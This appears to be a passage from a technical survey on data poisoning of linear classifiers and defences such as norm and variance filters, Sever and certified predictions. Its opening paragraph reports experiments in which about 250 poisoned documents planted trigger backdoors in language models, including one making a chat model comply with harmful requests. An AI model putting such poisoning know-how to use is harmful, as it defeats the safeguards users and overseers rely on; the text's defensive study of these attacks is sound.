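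The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

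These results are consistent with the calculation in which 100 bad points lose their influence, because the attacks have different goals. An adversary who wants errors on ordinary clean points has to outweigh the opposing clean examples, whose number grows with n. A backdoor affects only inputs with the trigger, which rarely appears in clean training data, so few clean examples counteract it.

A linear classifier can have a backdoor too. Suppose one feature is zero in every clean example, and the adversary sets it to 1 in a few bad examples labeled +1. The clean examples don't affect that feature's weight, so a support vector machine without a penalty on large weights can raise that weight until the bad examples have no loss, whether there are a thousand clean examples or a billion. The classifier then labels almost any input +1 if the feature is large enough. Its error on clean data does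 not change, so the attack does no harm under the definition of error used here.

The learning method also matters. In the averaging classifier, the weight on the trigger feature is k/n, so a fixed number of bad examples loses its influence as n grows, even over inputs with the trigger. Souly and colleagues trained neural networks with hundreds of millions of parameters or more, which can learn an exception for a rare phrase without changing much else. The number of poisoned documents needed to teach such a network an exception comes from experiments, and the bounds for linear classifiers neither predict it nor rule it out.

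## Checking directions as well as norms in high dimensions

Bad points can move the average by a distance ηR, which does not shrink with more data. This distance is large in high dimensions because clean points have norms near √d, so a norm filter must also let through bad points with norms near √d, and these can all lie in one direction.

However, lining up the bad points increases the variance in their shared direction. Along any direction u, the clean points have an average squared component (u·x)² of about 1. If the bad points all lie at distance R in the direction u, each has a squared component of R², so together they add ηR² to the average over the training set. With R = 100 and η = 1%, they add 100, compared with about 1 from the clean points. The data therefore vary about a hundred times as much in that direction as in any other, even though each bad point has an ordinary norm. A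 direction filter searches for such directions and removes the points that are extreme in them.

### What a cap on the variance guarantees

Suppose that n points remain, a share η of them bad, and that the average of (u·x)² over all n points is at most s² in every direction u. The bad points move the average of y·x by some vector. If u is the direction of that vector, its length is at most

(1/n) Σ |u·x|, summed over the bad points.

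By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of N non-negative numbers is at most √N times the square root of the sum of their squares. Here N is ηn. The squares add up to at most ns², because the bad points are part of the data that satisfy the cap. The bad points therefore move the average by at most

(1/n) · √(ηn) · √(ns²) = s√η.

The dimension does not appear in this bound. Spreading the bad points over several directions does not help the adversary, because their combined pull has a single direction and the cap applies in that direction too.

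The norm filter alone gave a limit of ηR. The new limit is lower when R² exceeds s²/η. Since R² is close to d and s is close to 1, this happens when d exceeds roughly 1/η. With η = 1% and s² = 1.5, both limits are about 0.12 in 100 dimensions, and the averaging classifier's worst error is 4.9% under either. With the norm filter alone, the worst error rises to 14% in 1,000 dimensions and 100% in 10,000. Adding the variance cap keeps it at 4.9% in both cases, apart from sampling error.

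The cap is somewhat stronger than this because the clean points contribute about 0.99 of the allowed 1.5 in every direction, which leaves only 0.51 for the bad points. Repeating the calculation with 0.51 in place of s² limits the shift to 0.07 and the error to 2.9%. To reach that limit, the adversary would give each bad point a component of about 7 in the chosen direction and make up the rest of its norm in random directions.

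The sample size limits how low the defender can set s². In 10,000 dimensions, the largest variance of a clean Gaussian sample in any direction is about 1.2 with a million examples, but about 4 with 10,000. With 10,000 examples, a cap of 1.5 would therefore force the filter to discard clean data. The defender also has to know the variance of the clean data, just as they had to know its scale to choose R.

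### The filter step by step

A direction filter for data centred on the origin works as follows:

1. Discard every point with norm above R.
2. Find the direction u in which the average of (u·x)² is largest. This is the leading eigenvector of the d × d matrix that averages the products of every pair of features.
3. If that average is at most s², stop and train on the remaining points.
4. Otherwise, discard the points for which |u·x| exceeds a cut-off t, and return to step 2.

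For example, a dataset might have a million Gaussian examples in 10,000 dimensions, with 10,000 bad points at distance 100 in one direction. Step 2 finds that direction, where the average squared component is 101. Even among a million clean points, a component above 6 in a given direction is unlikely, so a cut-off of t = 6 removes all the bad points and almost certainly no clean ones. The largest average then falls to about 1.2, and the filter stops.

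Klivans and colleagues proved that a filter of this kind works on data spread uniformly over a sphere. Rescaled to variance 1, their version uses 10 log n for both the variance cap and the squared cut-off t². The proof compares what each round removes:

- The clean points contribute at most 2 to the average of (u·x)². If the average exceeds 10 log n, the bad points must contribute more than 9 log n.
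- Bad points below the cut-off contribute at most 5 log n, because they make up at most half the data.
- The bad points above the cut-off therefore contribute at least 4 log n. Each has norm √d and so a squared component of at most d, which means that there are at least 4n log n/d of them.

Each round also removes at most 6d log n clean points. No bad points remain after about d/log n rounds, so the filter discards on the order of d² clean points in all, which is negligible if n is much larger than d².

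These constants are better suited to the proof than to practical use. With a million examples, 10 log n is 138, so the variance of 101 in the example would not trigger the published filter, and every bad point would remain.

### Why the norm cut comes first

In the proof, the number of bad points removed in each round is at least their total contribution divided by the most that one point can contribute. Without a limit on norms, a single point could account for the whole excess, and a round might remove only that point.

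An adversary could exploit this in the example by placing one bad point along each of the 10,000 axes, at distance 10,000. Each point adds 100 to the variance along its own axis, so the filter might need 10,000 rounds, each computing a new eigenvector of a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix. A norm cut removes all of these points in one pass.

For log-concave data, Klivans and colleagues discard every point with norm above √(3d log n) before looking at directions. With high probability, this removes only bad points, and it limits the number of later rounds to order d. The norm cut also keeps a few distant clean points from inflating the sample variance, which can happen when the data has heavy tails.

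### How the noise tolerance rose

The direction filter is one of a series of methods that raised the corruption rate an efficient algorithm can tolerate while still reaching a target error ε. Kearns and Li's general-purpose method trains on random subsamples in the hope that one contains no bad examples. A linear classifier needs more examples as the dimension d grows, so this works only for corruption rates of order ε/d. For data on the sphere, averaging tolerates a higher rate, and adding Kalai and colleagues' check for points that lie too close together raises it further.

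With the direction filter, Klivans and colleagues reduced the tolerance's dependence on the dimension to a logarithm. On the sphere, capping the variance leaves an error of order √η, up to that logarithm, so the tolerance is of order ε². For log-concave data, the tolerance is smaller by another factor of ε because boosting reweights the examples. Reweighting can raise the bad points' share from η to η/ε, and the average of the reweighted clean points may have a length of only ε/8. The filter caps the spread at order log(d/ε), so the bad points' pull is of order log(d/ε)·√(η/ε). To keep that pull below the length of the clean average, η must be at most of order ε³/log²(d/ε).

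Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, reached a tolerance of order ε on the same data. Their method needs only a moderate error rate within each of the narrowing bands described in the previous section, because errors there affect only the small share of clean points in that band.

The adversary does best by putting every bad point in the last band. If this band holds 2% of the clean data and η is 0.2%, bad points make up about 9% of the examples in it. A method that withstands 9% corruption at a moderate error rate can therefore still complete this last step. The last band holds a share of order ε of the clean data, so the method tolerates an overall corruption rate of a constant times ε. Shen reports that later work achieved the same order of tolerance under strong contamination.

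| Method | Clean data | Tolerated η | At ε = 10%, d = 10,000 | Idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li | Any | ε/d | 0.001% | Look for a subsample without bad points |
| Kalai and colleagues, averaging | Sphere | ε/√d | 0.1% | Let clean points outweigh bad ones of equal norm |
| Kalai and colleagues, with pair check | Sphere | ε/(d log(d/ε))^(1/4) | 0.5% | Discard points that lie too close together |
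| Klivans and colleagues | Sphere | ε²/log(d/ε) | 0.09% | Cap the variance in every direction |
| Klivans and colleagues | Log-concave, variance 1 | ε³/log²(d/ε) | 0.0008% | Combine the cap with boosting |
| Awasthi and colleagues | Log-concave, variance 1 | ε | 10% | Apply the cap within narrowing bands |

The percentages come from setting all constants to 1, so they only show how the formulas scale. With those constants, the direction filter's guarantee on the sphere is worse than the pair check's until d reaches nearly 90 million, because its error shrinks only as √η, while the pair check's shrinks in proportion to η. The direction filter gains most when the dimension is very high or the corruption rate is not very small.

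### Shen's algorithm

Shen combines the norm cut and the variance cap with a support vector machine. Talwar's analysis compares the pull of the clean points in a thin slab with the pull of the bad points, which it limits only through their norms. Shen limits the bad points' pull through the variance instead.

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Discard every point with norm above r + log(9n/δ), where r is the largest allowed distance of a cluster centre from the origin and δ is the permitted probability of failure.
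2. Give each remaining point a weight between 0 and 1, so that the weighted average of (u·x)² is at most 2(1/d + r²) in every direction. The total weight may fall short of the number of points by at most a share ξ, set to twice the assumed limit on η.
3. Minimise the weighted hinge loss over classifiers of length at most 1/γ.

The second step gives points gradual weights instead of keeping or removing each one entirely, as a direction filter does. The defender can't choose weights that directly minimise the bad points' combined pull without knowing which points are bad, but can compute the variance of the whole weighted dataset, which bounds that pull by the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as before. Each direction imposes one linear condition on the weights, so finding them is a linear programme.

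The theorem assumes that the clean data are an equal mixture of at most 64 log-concave clusters, each with variance at most 1/d in every direction. The cluster centres lie within 2γ of the origin, and every clean point lies at least γ from the boundary, where γ is at least 16 log(2/ε)/√d and ε is the target error. Each cluster's standard deviation is at most 1/√d in any direction, so for a target error of 1%, the clean points must be at least about 85 standard deviations from the boundary, and few real datasets have classes that far apart.

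Shen also has a version that requires a margin only at the cluster centres, but that margin must be much larger. In 10,000 dimensions, with ε and δ both 1%, the centres must lie about 21,700 standard deviations from the boundary.

The assumption about the centres is what removes γ from the tolerated rate. The weighted bad points pull with a total strength of at most n√ξ times the square root of the variance cap, and this root is roughly proportional to r. The clean points in the slab pull with a strength proportional to γn. Since r is at most 2γ, both sides scale with γ, and it cancels. What remains is a condition on ρ, the share of clean points in the slab:

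ρ ≥ 16 (1/(γ√d) + r/γ + 1) √η.

With 64 clusters, the proof guarantees only ρ = 1/256. The factor in front of √η is at most 64, so √η can be up to 2⁻¹⁴ and η up to 2⁻²⁸. The published limit of 2⁻³² is sixteen times stricter than this arithmetic requires. With two clusters, ρ rises to 1/8 and the same condition allows about one bad example in 150,000. Shen made little effort to optimise the constants, but says this approach cannot get close to a rate of one half.

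"Constant" therefore means that the tolerated rate does not fall as the target error shrinks or the dimension grows, not that the rate is large. At a rate of 2⁻³², a dataset of a million examples has about one chance in 4,300 of containing a bad example. The theorem still covers samples with some corruption, because it requires n = 2¹⁷·d·log⁴(8d/(εδ)) examples. For d = 100 and ε = δ = 1%, that is about 840 billion examples, of which about 195 may be bad.

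The older analysis gives a better guarantee in any realistic number of dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, with 64 clusters, a target error of 1% and the smallest margin Shen allows, Talwar's argument shows that the same norm cut tolerates about one bad example in 14,000 without any reweighting. That rate falls as 1/√d, but it drops below 2⁻³² only beyond 10¹⁴ dimensions. This compares only proven guarantees, and the reweighted method may do much better in practice.

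### Sparse classifiers

When the true classifier uses only k of the d features, Zeng and Shen's version needs a sample of order k² log⁵ d instead of d log⁴ d. Ignoring constants, the first is smaller when k² log d is less than d. With 10,000 features, that requires k to be below about 33.

Two changes make a smaller sample sufficient. The training step limits the sum of the absolute weights as well as the length of the weight vector, which favours classifiers with few non-zero weights. The reweighting step caps the variance only in directions that meet the same limits, because a sample smaller than d always has high variance in at least one direction. Finding the sparse direction with the highest variance is NP-hard, so Zeng and Shen solve a relaxed version with a semidefinite programme.

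The tolerated rate is 2⁻²⁸, under similar assumptions about clusters and margin. Zeng and Shen say that more careful constants would raise it to 2⁻⁹ divided by the square of the number of clusters, or one bad example in 2,048 for two clusters. They also prove that any method needs at least order k·log(d/k) examples, even without corruption. When the data are corrupted, known limits for a broad class of efficient algorithms suggest that order k² may be close to the fewest examples possible.

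### The cost of checking only the variance

A variance cap can miss bad points that shift the average. *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (Li, 2026) describes clean data in which a share 2η of the points form two small clusters, at distance σ/√η on either side of the origin. The adversary adds a share η of bad points in the same two places. With η = 1%, the clusters are 10σ from the origin, and the bad points can move the average by σ√η = 0.1σ while adding only σ² to the variance.

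A filter that ignores labels cannot separate these bad points from their clean neighbours. Li proves that any such variance-based reweighting leaves, on average, at least a third of the bad points' pull. The √η in Shen's bound is therefore a limit of the method itself, and a sharper proof could improve only the constant.

If the filter also caps the fourth moment, the average of (u·x)⁴, the bad points' pull falls to order η^(3/4). Ignoring constants, that is about 3% at η = 1%, instead of 10%. Capping higher moments brings the exponent closer to 1, but the constant grows and the running time rises steeply. In the two-cluster example, the clean points in the clusters also raise the fourth moment, so a filter with a tight cap would have to discard them along with the bad points.

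Li also disputes that the logarithm in Shen's margin condition can be removed. Shen expects that running the algorithm inside the narrowing bands of Awasthi and colleagues would reduce the required margin to order 1/√d. Li argues that a method that reweights only once, using low-order moments, needs either a larger margin or a much longer running time to reach a small target error. Both may be right, since running the algorithm inside the bands would mean reweighting many times.

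### Checking gradients instead of points

The filters so far examine the points before training, while *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) examines how each point affects the trained classifier. It first trains on all the data and computes each point's gradient, the vector that shows how the point's loss changes with the weights. It subtracts the mean gradient, finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, and scores each point by the square of its gradient's component in that direction. It then discards the highest-scoring points, retrains and repeats.

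For a support vector machine, an example with no hinge loss has zero gradient. Sever therefore ignores variation among points that do not affect the boundary. It also works with other losses and needs only a standard training routine and one singular-vector calculation per round.

The guarantee holds under strong contamination. If the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, Sever ends at weights where the average clean gradient has norm at most of order σ√η, in any dimension. For the hinge and logistic losses, the excess loss is then of order η^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, if few clean points lie near any one hyperplane. The variance assumption can fail in practice. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often vary strongly in a few directions for legitimate reasons, and a filter may wrongly flag those directions as an attack.

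Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on the Enron spam corpus, which has 5,116 features. The rival filters removed points that were far from the class mean, had a large loss or had a large gradient. The distance filter is the norm filter with distances measured from the class centres. To generate the bad points, they used an improved version of Steinhardt and colleagues' attack, with 96 settings.

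| Bad points, relative to clean data | Defence | Highest test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3% |
| 1% | Rival filters | 13.4% to 20.5% |
| 1% | Sever, two rounds | 7.3% |
| 3% | Sever, two rounds | 13.5% |

At 3%, six attacks accounted for the high errors. Some of the bad points were classified correctly in the first round, so their gradients were zero and Sever could not detect them. They harmed the classifier only after the filter had removed other points. With a third round, the error under these attacks was at most 7.4%.

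The comparison favours Sever in one respect, because the attack was built to get past filters based on distance and loss. Diakonikolas and colleagues looked for the attack settings that harmed Sever most, but did not design a new attack against it. Sever also removed more points than the adversary had added. It removed about three times the overall share of bad points from each class, spread over the rounds, to guard against attacks on the smaller class alone.

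Simulated Gaussian data with 500 features gave a similar result. When the attack was strongest against the loss filter, adding 1.5% bad points pushed that filter's error above 30%, while Sever's stayed close to the 5.8% error on clean data. Sever's highest error was 9.05%. In a separate test on linear regression, most of the other filters did worse than no filter because they removed mainly clean points, which increased the share of bad ones.

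### When there are too many parameters

Another defence leaves all the points in place and limits the influence of each gradient during training. It can clip long gradients to a fixed length, or replace their average with the geometric median. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, proves that neither protects linear or logistic regression with enough parameters. If there are H clean and P bad examples, the adversary can choose any weights it likes and make training stop there once

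d ≥ 169 (H/P)².

The theorem assumes that the clean points are equally likely to lie in every direction and that the number of clean examples, H, is at least 6,272·d·log d. With one bad example per hundred clean ones, it applies only to classifiers with at least about 1.7 million parameters, and at that size it requires roughly 150 billion clean examples. It shows that training stays at the adversary's chosen weights if it reaches them, but doesn't show that training will reach them.

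The proof relies on every gradient pulling equally hard on the geometric median. In high dimensions, the unit vectors of the clean gradients largely cancel. Their average has length at most 12/√d, so the total pull of H clean gradients is at most 12H/√d. If P bad examples have a gradient of exactly zero at the chosen weights, they can hold the median at zero against any pull weaker than P.

One easy example is a point at the origin, which has zero gradient for every choice of weights in logistic regression without an offset. No norm filter centred on the origin would remove it, but under plain averaging it only makes the average gradient slightly shorter.

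Hoang's condition is roughly η ≥ 13/√d when solved for the corruption rate. This has the same form as the breakdown rate of 0.80/√d for averaging after a norm filter, but the constant is larger because the condition covers every target and both defences. If logistic regression starts from zero weights on Gaussian data, with labels that follow the true classifier exactly, the average unit gradient has length 0.80/√d. Bad points at the origin therefore stop training at the first step once P/H exceeds 0.80/√d. In 10,000 dimensions, that takes about 0.8% of the data, the same share that can cancel the clean average.

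The two results agree because clipping and the geometric median limit the length of each gradient but not how many gradients point the same way. The bound s√η implies that not every aggregation rule has this problem, at least when the clean gradients have limited variance and the sample is large enough. Hoang leaves that question open but suggests that the problem may be general. In the logistic example, the mean of the clean gradients has length 0.40, and their standard deviation is about 0.5 in each direction. A variance cap slightly above the clean level would limit the bad points' pull at η = 1% to about 0.05 or 0.06 in any dimension, so training would keep moving towards the true classifier.

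A defender without a direction check can reduce the number of features instead. In Hoang's simulations with 5,000 clean examples, the error first fell as the model gained parameters and then rose again, and the best number of parameters was smaller when there were more bad examples. Linear classifiers trained on images of digits and clothing showed the same pattern with as few as 60 bad examples per 60,000. These experiments did not test a norm filter, because they inserted harmful gradients directly and used aggregation rules that trim values or take medians in each coordinate. But the 1/√d rule also favors fewer features. Cutting 10,000 features to 1,000 raises the breakdown rate of averaging from about 0.8% to about 2.4%, which is worthwhile if the discarded features carry little information about the label.

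## The error that no filter can remove

A corrupted example can have the same features as clean examples and differ only in its label. Checks on distance and direction cannot detect it, and some error remains whatever the defender does.

### The proof of Kearns and Li's limit

Suppose the clean data contain only two points, u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The classifiers with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) both label u as +1, but the first labels v as +1 and the second labels it as −1. One of them is the true classifier. Clean examples fall on v with probability m = η/(1 − η) and on u otherwise. Whenever the adversary controls an example, it submits v with the wrong label. The training data then consist of:

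- v with the right label, in a share (1 − η)m = η of the examples
- v with the wrong label, also in a share η
- u with the label +1, in the remaining 1 − 2η

The data look the same whichever classifier is true, so a larger sample doesn't help. A deterministic rule has to pick one label for v, and if that label is wrong, the rule's error is m, which is 1.01% at η = 1%. Both points have norm 1, so a norm filter around the origin keeps both or discards both.

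This version of the proof comes from *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026). Kearns and Li gave the learner separate sources of positive and negative examples. Diochnos adds that a higher corruption rate cannot help the learner, because the adversary can supply honest examples in place of the extra corrupted ones.

Choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors matches the limit. The true classifier is wrong only on bad examples, of which there are at most ηn, so the chosen one makes at most ηn errors in all. Even if all of these fall on clean examples, they make up at most a share η/(1 − η) of the clean data. However, Talwar notes that for linear classifiers, even coming close to the fewest errors is computationally hard in the worst case.

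### Half the limit with randomised predictions

In the two-point example, a learner that flips a coin at v is wrong half the time in either case, so its error is m/2. No learner can do better in both cases, because its chances of being wrong at v in the two cases add up to one. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved this lower limit in 1999, but with samples of ordinary size they could only get the error down to 6/7 of the deterministic limit. Blanc gets it down to half of the deterministic limit, plus any chosen ε, with on the order of d/ε² examples.

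Flipping a fair coin is the right strategy only when the two labels are equally common. Suppose v appears with the label +1 in 2% of the examples and with −1 in 1%. If +1 is correct, η is 1% and v makes up 2/99 of the clean data. The target error is half of 1/99, so the learner can answer −1 at most 25% of the time. If −1 is correct, η is 2% and any answer meets the target. To meet the target in both cases, the learner should answer +1 at least 75% of the time.

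Blanc's algorithm builds a mixture of classifiers that produces such probabilities. In each round, it adds the classifier that fits the data well but conflicts most with the current predictions. To label a point, it usually draws seven classifiers from the mixture and takes their majority vote, but with probability 3/19 it uses the prediction of just one. If two-thirds of the mixture predicts +1, the answer is +1 about 80% of the time.

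Each round requires finding a classifier with the fewest weighted errors, so the algorithm has the same computational difficulty as the simpler rule. Its output is also no longer a single linear classifier. Blanc proves that for some classes of classifiers, even a random mixture of members cannot reach the optimal error, so reaching it requires another kind of output, such as a majority vote.

The factor of two depends on a single point having all the disputed probability. If many points share it, a deterministic rule can label about half of them one way and the rest the other, and be wrong on only about half. Blanc shows that any randomised rule can be converted into a deterministic one in this way, with almost no increase in error, if no single point is very common.

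Under strong contamination, the limits are higher:

| What the adversary may do | Best deterministic rule | Best randomised rule | At η = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | ½ · η/(1 − η) | 1.01% and 0.51% |
| Strong contamination, clean distribution unknown | 2η | 3η/2 | 2% and 1.5% |
| Strong contamination, clean distribution known | 2η | η | 2% and 1% |
| Change labels of its choice | 2η | η | 2% and 1% |

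The 3η/2 error comes from the adversary's ability to delete examples. Suppose the clean data contain many rare points and two common ones, v and z, each with probability about η. The adversary deletes nearly all the examples at z and gives the few that remain the wrong label, so that z looks like one of the rare points. It replaces the deleted examples with copies of v under the wrong label, so that v appears equally often with each label. The learner gets z wrong, which adds η to its error, and gets v wrong half the time, which adds η/2.

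A learner given the frequency of each point in the clean distribution would detect that z is missing. A trusted sample without labels is enough for this, and it lowers the limit from 3η/2 to η. Blanc leaves open whether an efficient algorithm can reach η.

The best predictions also depend on what the adversary can change. Suppose it can change only labels. In the example with labels at 2% and 1%, v then makes up 3% of the clean data whichever label is correct. To keep the error within η in both cases, the learner must answer +1 exactly two-thirds of the time. Malicious noise requires 75% instead, and Blanc uses this conflict to prove that no single algorithm is optimal for both kinds of adversary.

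### Gaussian data

Some error is unavoidable even if the clean data are Gaussian. Two classifiers whose weights differ by an angle of 1.8 degrees disagree on 1.01% of Gaussian points, all within two narrow wedges. With η = 1%, the adversary can draw points at random from these wedges and give them the wrong label. As in the two-point example, the data then look the same whichever classifier is true. Any rule mislabels each point in the wedges in one of the two cases, so its error is at least 0.51% in the worse case.

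The linear classifier halfway between the two has that error in both cases, so randomising does not help here. A Gaussian point's norm does not depend on its direction, so the bad points have the same distribution of norms as the clean ones. A norm filter around the origin therefore removes both at the same rate and leaves η unchanged.

In 100 dimensions, the averaging classifier's worst error after norm filtering was 4.9%, about ten times this limit. The method of Awasthi and colleagues keeps the error at order η in any dimension, so the growth with √d comes from the norm filter, not the problem itself.

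### Data with bounded variance

If the defender knows only that the variance is at most σ², no method can locate the mean more accurately than order σ√η. Two cases in one dimension show why:

- All clean points are at zero, and the adversary puts its share η of the data at σ/√η.
- The clean distribution itself has a share η of its points at σ/√η and the rest at zero, and the adversary submits honest examples.

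The second distribution has variance (1 − η)σ², so it satisfies the assumption. The training data are identical in the two cases, but the true means are 0 and σ√η. Any estimate is therefore off by at least σ√η/2 in one of them.

With σ = 1 and η = 1%, the distant points are at 10, and the two means differ by 0.1. The cautious cut-off 2σ√(d/η) is 20 in one dimension, so the filter keeps the distant points. A cut-off below 10 would remove them, giving the right mean in the first case but the wrong one in the second. Gaussian data does not have this ambiguity, because 1% of a clean sample cannot lie ten standard deviations from the centre.

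This limit applies to estimating a mean and does not carry over directly to classification. The rule with the fewest training errors never computes a mean, and its error on the clean training points is at most η/(1 − η), whatever their variance. Guarantees for averaging and for robust gradient estimates contain a √η because these methods rely on means, which are much easier to compute than the rule with the fewest training errors.

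### When the error can fall below the corruption rate

The two-point example requires a small, isolated group of clean points that another classifier can misclassify with little penalty. No such group exists when the clean data are dense and separated by a margin.

Suppose the clean data have a margin γ and satisfy Talwar's dense pancake condition with width γ/2, so that in every direction all but a fraction β of the clean points have at least a share ρ of the clean data as close neighbours. Consider a rival classifier that mislabels one of these well-surrounded points:

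1. The mislabelled point is on the wrong side of the rival's boundary, so its neighbours are at most γ/2 past the boundary on the correct side.
2. If the rival were the true classifier, clean points would have to be at least γ from its boundary. All these neighbours would then have to be bad.
3. They make up at least ρ(1 − η) of the training data, but the adversary controls only η.

If ρ is above η/(1 − η), the rival cannot be the true classifier. A learner with unlimited computing time can then pick any classifier that puts all but a share η of the data on the correct side by at least γ, and its error will be at most β, apart from sampling error. With ρ = 5%, this works for corruption rates up to about 4.7%, and β can be far smaller than that.

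The argument uses the number of bad points but not their norms. Talwar's and Shen's guarantees for the hinge loss rule out rival classifiers in a similar way, but they tolerate less corruption because a bad point's influence on the weights grows with its norm.

### Flipped labels

A norm filter with one common centre cannot detect flipped labels, and it can slightly increase their share. If 1% of the labels are wrong and the filter discards the 5% of points farthest from the centre, all correctly labelled, the share of wrong labels rises to 1.05%.

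The harm from flipped labels depends on who chooses them. Diochnos describes a model in which chance decides which labels the adversary may change. Learning is then possible at any noise rate below one half, because correct labels still outnumber wrong ones at every point in a large enough sample. If the adversary can also move the points, Kearns and Li's limit on the noise rate is about 1% for a target error of 1%.

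An adversary who chooses which labels to flip can do more harm. As shown earlier, flipping 1% of the labels can force any learner to have an error of at least 1%. On Gaussian data, the averaging classifier's worst error under such an attack was 2.3%, which is at most about twice the best possible. A norm filter can do little to reduce that difference.

### Correct labels on badly chosen points

Examples with correct labels can still harm learning if an adversary chooses where to put them. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies an adversary who sees n clean examples and the true classifier, then adds points of its choice with their true labels. The learner's error is still measured only on fresh points from the clean distribution.

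Without added points, the best achievable error is of order d/n, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. For linear classifiers through the origin, d equals the number of features. The one-inclusion graph algorithm achieves this order, but an adversary can force its expected error to 1/4 by adding as many points as there were clean ones, even when the VC dimension is 1. The algorithm's guarantee relies on the test point being interchangeable with the training points, which is no longer true once the adversary adds its points. If the adversary must choose them without seeing the clean sample, the guarantee holds again.

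Choosing any classifier that fits all the training data is safer. Its expected error stays at order (d/n) log(n/d), however many points the adversary adds. The true classifier labels the added points correctly, so at least one classifier fits all the data. Any classifier that does so also fits the n clean points, so the usual bounds apply. Larsen and colleagues do not know whether any method can avoid the extra logarithm.

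The averaging classifier does not have this protection. On Gaussian data, the adversary can place all its points in one direction at the cut-off radius, just on the correct side of the true boundary, so that they pull the weights in a direction almost at right angles to w*. With d = 100, η = 1% and R = 12, the error is 4.8%, compared with 4.9% when the adversary can also mislabel them. Correct labels matter more with d = 10,000 and R = 103, where the same attack causes an error of 29% but wrong labels could reverse the classifier completely.

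Correct labels help a support vector machine much more. With weights w*/γ, a correctly labelled point has a hinge loss of at most 1 wherever it lies, compared with up to 1 + R/γ for a mislabelled point. In the earlier example with η = 1% and R/γ = 10, the error bound on clean training points falls from 11.1% to 1.01%. The bound no longer depends on R, so the norm filter does not improve it against this adversary.

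### Certifying a single prediction

A low overall error does not guarantee that any particular input is classified correctly. An adversary who cares about one email can aim the whole attack at it, for example by making it one of the disputed points. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) therefore give guarantees for individual predictions. Their learner makes a prediction and states how much corruption the training data can contain before the prediction is no longer certain to be correct. The guarantee holds even if the adversary knew the test point in advance.

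Counting training errors can provide such a guarantee. The true classifier is wrong only on corrupted examples. If every linear classifier that labels x as −1 gets at least 50 training examples wrong, the label +1 is correct unless the adversary corrupted at least 50 examples.

The opening example had twenty-five clean points at each of the corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with the sign of the first coordinate as the label. A classifier through the origin that labels (1, 1) as −1 must also label (−1, −1) as +1, so it gets at least 50 examples wrong. The prediction +1 at (1, 1) is therefore certain with up to 49 corrupted examples. Adding the bad point at (−300, 0), which reversed the averaging classifier, doesn't change this number, because each example counts once, however far away it is.

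The learner cannot certify the point (0.1, 1), even though all hundred training examples are clean. The weights (1, 0) and (1, −0.5) both fit every example but give this point different labels, so the learner has to abstain. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, a 2021 paper, measures how often certificates are useful as the probability that a prediction is both correct and certified against at least b corruptions. In the opening example, this probability is 100% for b up to 49, because every clean point lies at a corner.

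Checking every possible classifier is slow in general, but Balcan and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for linear classifiers on log-concave data. When there are more features than training examples, linear classifiers can usually fit any training labels and still give a new point either label, so the learner abstains on almost every new point. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) addresses this problem with a modified guarantee that accounts for the classifiers' complexity.

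Blum and Nguyen (2026), in *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression*, extend the idea to numerical predictions. A single number is practically impossible to certify, so they compute the exact set of values the true function could take at the test point. They assume the function changes by at most L per unit of distance and at most b training examples are corrupted.

In their example, L = 1 and b = 1. Two training points with values 10 and −10 each lie at distance 1 from the test point, and a third with value 0 lies at distance 10. The first two points are at most 2 apart, so their values cannot both be correct. If 10 is correct, the answer lies between 9 and 11, and the third point limits it to at most 10. Similarly, if −10 is correct, the answer lies between −10 and −9. The certified set is therefore two separate intervals, and neither contains 0, the average of the three values.

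For large datasets, Blum and Nguyen look for pairs whose values conflict in this way instead of trying every possible set of b corrupted examples. An example that conflicts with more than b others must be corrupted, because if it were clean, all of those others would be corrupted. After the algorithm removes such examples, few conflicts remain, and its total running time is of order n² + b⁴. If no two examples conflict, the certified set is a single interval, which takes time proportional to n to compute.

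## Testing the filter against an attacker who knows it

The bounds in the earlier sections cover every possible attack, but many are too loose to predict the error on a real dataset. An experiment gives an exact figure for the one attack tested. Even if that attack does little harm, a better one may still succeed, so the measured error is only a lower limit on the worst case.

### A filter that stopped careless attacks

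*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) tested outlier filters against attacks that earlier researchers had designed to damage a linear classifier as much as possible. These attacks adjust each bad point to raise the classifier's loss and require only that every feature stay within its valid range, so the bad points can end up far from the clean data. In a two-dimensional illustration where the attacker had to stay inside a square, the single bad point ended up on the square's edge, well away from the clean points with the same label.

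The defender in these tests had a small set of verified examples. In the version shown below, the filter measured the distance from each new point to the nearest of 20 verified examples of its labelled class, and discarded the point if that distance was larger than for 99% of the verified examples. A norm filter measures distance from a single centre instead, but both methods discard points that lie far from the clean data.

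| Task | Bad points | Error without a filter | Error with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, 200 training emails | None | 11.2% | 11.3% |
| Spam | 20%, damage-maximising attack | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Spam | 20%, flipped labels | 18.0% | 14.9% |
| Digits 1 and 7, 800 training images | None | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 20%, damage-maximising attack | 39.1% | 7.0% |

The filter undid nearly all the harm from the damage-maximising attack on spam and most of it on digits. Flipping labels did less harm than that attack when there was no filter but more when there was one, because a flipped label often leaves a point at an ordinary distance from its new class. Neither attack tried to evade the filter, so these results don't show how well it would work against an attacker who did. Paudice and colleagues recommend that future attacks take detection into account.

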